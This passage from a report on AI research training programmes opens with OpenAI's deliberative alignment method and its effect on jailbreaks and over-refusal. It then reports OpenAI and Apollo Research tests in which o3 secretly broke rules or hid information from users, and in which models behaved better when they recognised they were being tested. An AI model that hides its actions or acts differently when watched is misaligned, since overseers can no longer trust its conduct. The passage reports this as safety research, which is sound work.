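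They began by giving a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and had it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which could also see the policy, scored the results, and the team kept the good ones. They then deleted the policy from the requests and trained the model on what remained, so it had to learn what the policy said and when it applied. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the second model judging the answers. Nobody had to write any reasoning or answers by hand.

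OpenAI used the method on its o1 models, which became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and also refused fewer harmless requests. These two aims usually conflict, because the easiest way to make a model safer is to have it refuse more, so improving both is a good result. The evidence came from OpenAI itself and covered only its own models and policies.

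In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried the method on a harder problem, training models not to take covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which itself made them behave better, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

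Later work found other limits. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model, which has not had this training, and proposes a way to reduce that behaviour when the model answers. If the attribution is right, the training does not fully replace what a model learned earlier.

### Dean and Le leave Google

By the time Zoph returned to Google, the senior people behind much of this work were leaving. In June, at about the time Zoph was leaving OpenAI, Noam Shazeer had announced that he was moving there. On August 5, Google announced that Jeff Dean was also leaving, after 27 years, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Dean had represented the residency publicly, inviting applications and reporting on its first class.

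Quoc Le, Zoph's co-author on neural architecture search, left Google with Dean. They and two other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat and Oriol Vinyals, were founding Discovery Loop, a company for machine learning, science and engineering. Jungco (2026) reported in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* that Google is investing in the company and providing computing power. Zoph announced his return to Google three weeks later, on August 26, Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat reported in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*.

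## Sara Hooker, Cohere and the training programmes that followed

Sara Hooker was also a Google Brain resident. She drew on that experience at Cohere, a much smaller company than Google, where she ran a research lab and started a training programme. OpenAI had opened a residency a few months earlier, and Anthropic started a fellowship in 2025.

### From economics to Google Brain

Hooker grew up in several African countries, including Mozambique and Kenya, and went to college in Minnesota on a full scholarship. She hoped to work at the World Bank, according to Fortune. The 2024 profile *Dr. Sara Hooker* lists a degree in economics and international relations and a first job as an economics analyst. In 2014 she founded Delta Analytics, whose volunteers analyse data for other non-profits. The next year she became a data analyst at Udemy, an online course company, where she built its first spam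 detector. In the evenings she took a 12-week AI course with fast.ai, a non-profit.

Hooker almost certainly did the residency, since conference biographies from MLconf and Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation, both call her an AI resident at Google Brain. The year is less certain. The profile *Dr. Sara Hooker* dates her acceptance to 2017, and Fortune says she worked with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton from that year but does not mention the residency. If 2017 is right, she was probably in the second class. The profile also says she stayed in the residency until 2022, which is surely a mistake, since nobody was a resident for that long. She must have spent most of those five years in a regular research job.

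At Google Brain, Hooker studied the effects of compressing models, which means shrinking them to run on cheaper hardware. According to AI Engineer's *Sara Hooker*, she showed that compression can reduce accuracy much more on unusual examples than it does overall. If rare cases make up 1% of a test and compression cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, that drop lowers the overall score by only 0.4 points, which is easy to miss.

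She also helped set up Google's research lab in Ghana and completed a doctorate in computer science at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

### Cohere For AI and the case for more ways in

In 2022, Cohere's co-founders Aidan Gomez and Nick Frosst invited Hooker to lead Cohere For AI, a new non-profit lab that Cohere funded but kept separate from its business. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the lab grew out of for.ai, a group that Gomez, Ivan Zhang and others had started in 2017 to connect beginners with experienced researchers.

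Gomez was an intern at Google Brain in 2017, while still a student at the University of Toronto, but he was never a resident. Descriptions of Cohere's founders as "Google Brain alums", as in Kahn's *Expanding access to cutting edge A.I. might be the key* (2022), can easily give the wrong impression.

Hooker told VentureBeat that she wanted to create "more points of entry" into machine learning. The usual way in is a bachelor's degree, then a master's, then a PhD, a path open to few people in much of the world. She objects to this partly because it is unfair, but she also thinks it makes research worse. She told Kahn that big companies fill their labs with people from the same academic groups, who all do research in the same way. She thinks hiring more widely speeds up progress, though people assume it slows it down.

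Her 2020 essay on the "hardware lottery" makes the related argument that ideas often win because they suit the chips that already exist. In Carnegie Council's *Responsible AI & the Ethical Trade-offs of Large Models, with Sara Hooker* (2024), her main example is neural networks, which took off in 2012 thanks to GPUs built for video games. Chip makers now design for neural networks, so it is getting harder to test an idea that needs a different kind of chip. If she is right, labs with the same chips and similarly trained researchers will tend to overlook the same ideas.

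The best evidence for Hooker's view is probably Aya, a language model that Cohere For AI built with almost 3,000 researchers around the world. It covers 101 languages, and a small team in one city could hardly have checked text in so many, so wide participation clearly helped. But languages are the most favourable case for her view, because local people know things about them that the big labs don't. Aya is not evidence that outsiders would also have better ideas about, say, how to design a network.

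### The Scholars Program

Hooker announced the Cohere For AI Scholars Program in a Cohere post on September 22, 2022. Applications were due by November 7, according to the trade news site Datanami.

Kahn reported that the programme barred anyone who had already published a machine learning paper, although most research jobs ask for publications. Cohere For AI, now called Cohere Labs, has since relaxed this rule. It requires no research experience and is especially interested in strong engineers who have published little or nothing.

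Scholars work full-time for eight months, starting in January. They can work from anywhere, which suits a programme meant to reach people far from the main AI cities. In *Charting new paths into ML research*, Cohere Labs describes the pay as an "industry competitive salary" but gives no figure. Mentors propose the projects, and the lab matches each scholar to one. Scholars can run large experiments on the lab's systems, but Cohere Labs does not say how much computing power each scholar gets.

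Applicants for the 2026 class wrote a personal statement and made a five-minute video about how they might extend one of Cohere's recent papers. Stöffelbauer (2025) describes these requirements in *Cohere Labs Scholars Program 2026*, which includes an application that had failed in the first round. Applicants therefore had to understand someone else's research well enough to build on it, even if they had never published their own.

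Cohere Labs counts three classes so far, with scholars from 18 countries, more than 25 mentors and 14 published papers. These figures are probably a little old, because Cohere Labs' *Research Scholar* advertised a class for January to August 2026, which would be the fourth if there has been one every year since 2023. One of the 14 papers tests whether adding code to a model's training text makes it better at tasks other than coding. Another is about mixture of experts, the design that Mirhoseini and Zoph worked on at Google.

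The lab does not publish how many people apply or get in, so it is hard to judge how much it has widened access. Its scholars have come from 18 countries, so there must have been at least about 18 of them. They have therefore published less than one paper each, while Google's first class published more than one per resident. However, the Google residents had four more months and many senior co-authors nearby.

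There is even less information about what scholars did next. Cohere Labs shows the logos of Cohere, Cohere Labs, Mosaic Research, Stanford AI and Nvidia but gives no names or numbers, so each logo could represent a single person.

The programme looks a lot like the Google residency, and Hooker may have copied something that had worked for her, though neither she nor Cohere seems to have said so. The lab does not mention the residency in its descriptions of the programme, and for.ai is at least as likely a model, since it already had the same purpose.

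Hooker left Cohere in 2025 and founded Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy. She was its chief executive in 2026. Its main system, AutoScientist, chooses the data, settings and training method for a specialised model together, so that customers need less expertise and computing power. This is another approach to the problem of access, because if it works well, some people who would have needed a year in a lab to build a model could build one without that year.

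### The OpenAI Residency

By 2018 OpenAI was training newcomers through programmes called Scholars and Fellows. In April 2022 it replaced them with a six-month residency that dropped most of the taught curriculum and put people straight onto live projects. Over the previous three years OpenAI had hired more than 20 people through the old programmes. They made up one in six of its technical staff, which implies a total of about 120.

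Jackie Hehir, who ran OpenAI's residency, described it in an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later posted online. She wanted people from fields such as physics, mathematics and neuroscience, not people who already worked at AI labs or planned a PhD in machine learning. OpenAI had even taken professional poker players because they were good at statistics. The residency did not require a degree, but residents had to be as strong technically as regular staff, and the interviews tested mathematics and coding.

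A mentor works closely with each resident for the first 60 to 90 days. After a starter project, the resident gets a more important one, and gives presentations halfway through and at the end. OpenAI was taking a little over 30 residents that year. Hehir said the residents did not compete for permanent jobs, which may make the residency less stressful than the one Wei remembers at Google.

Hart Andrin, a former resident, spoke at the same session. He had studied mathematics, taken one or two machine learning courses, and spent several years at hedge funds using statistics to predict the stock market. He did the residency in 2023 and stayed on as a research scientist. Andrin could not describe his own project, so he described a published one. In that project, a team trained a model to assess whether each step of a mathematical solution was correct. A language model then wrote many solutions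 to a problem, and the team kept the one that the first model scored highest. A resident on such a project might collect the data, train the scoring model and work out why the results were disappointing.

Andrin is only one case, and OpenAI chose him to speak to potential applicants. He also had less to learn than his background suggests, because he had already been building large systems to make predictions from data. He said the technical side of the move was not too hard and the culture was a bigger change, especially how much people helped each other.

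It is unclear how many residents stay. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported that nearly all who perform well get an offer. OpenAI decides who has performed well, however, so this is less informative than it sounds. Hehir called the rate very high but gave no percentage, though she said that everyone who had received an offer had accepted it.

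OpenAI may since have become more cautious about promising jobs. According to its *Residency 2026*, a job advertisement that has now closed, it might consider "some Residents" for permanent roles, depending on their performance and the needs of the business. By contrast, OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Early Career Cohort* offered students and recent graduates, especially winners of mathematics and programming contests, a permanent job from the first day instead of a six-month trial. They would start in June 2026 with a one-month bootcamp, on a salary of $295,000.

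### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its fellowship in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on AI safety research. By late 2026 Anthropic had cut it to four months and taken more than 200 fellows. Fellows need no PhD, publications or experience in machine learning. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor.

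At least in the pilot, fellows were not Anthropic employees. For the classes starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week in the US, or about $67,000 over four months. Over a full year, that rate would be close to the OpenAI Residency's. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. They mostly use openly available models and public services rather than Anthropic's internal systems, which makes publishing easier because there is less to keep secret.

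More than 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time. If that rate holds for all 200, it is over 70 people, more than twice the size of Google's first class. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic earlier reported that over 80% had "produced papers", but that may not be quite the same measure, and recent fellows may still be writing up their work.

OpenAI has copied something of this approach. In September 2026 OpenAI was due to start a five-month pilot fellowship for outside safety researchers.

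### What the later programmes kept and dropped

The table compares the four programmes. A blank cell means that the organisation does not seem to have published the information.

| | Google residency | Cohere Scholars Program | OpenAI Residency | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months, later up to 18 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Pay | Paid | "Industry competitive" salary | $18,300 a month (2026) | $3,850 a week in the US (2026) |
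| Experience required | A degree or equivalent, programming and some mathematics; little research needed | No research experience; strong engineering preferred | No degree; very strong mathematics and coding | No PhD, publications or machine learning experience |
| Supervision | One or more mentors, depending on the project | Mentors and the lab's research team | A dedicated mentor | Close mentorship from Anthropic researchers |
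| Choice of research | From a list, or the resident's own idea | The lab matches scholars to projects | Resident and mentor define the project together | Fellows choose from mentors' ideas |
| Publishing | Usual | The aim | | The aim |
| Hired afterwards | | | No overall rate; everyone offered a job had accepted by 2024 | Over 35% |

All three later programmes kept the Google residency's central idea of paying promising newcomers to do real research beside an experienced person. They also stayed open to people from other fields, and Cohere and Anthropic went further by dropping the requirement for a research record.

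The later programmes offered much less time and freedom than the residency. Google quoted one resident as having "complete control over my research", and Metz and Liu reported that Guan enjoyed choosing topics as different as computer vision and reinforcement learning. Google used both remarks to promote the residency, but Raffel's independent account is similar. Four months is too short to work on such a wide range of topics. A fellow or scholar whose first project fails also has much less time than Raffel did to find a second use for it.

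Publishing has changed most at OpenAI. Its residents have contributed to public papers, but Hehir warned that much of the research was so confidential that even applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement could learn little about it before they joined. Google's residents could show their papers to any employer, whereas an OpenAI resident who does not get a permanent job may have little to show other employers from the six months, even if the work was good.
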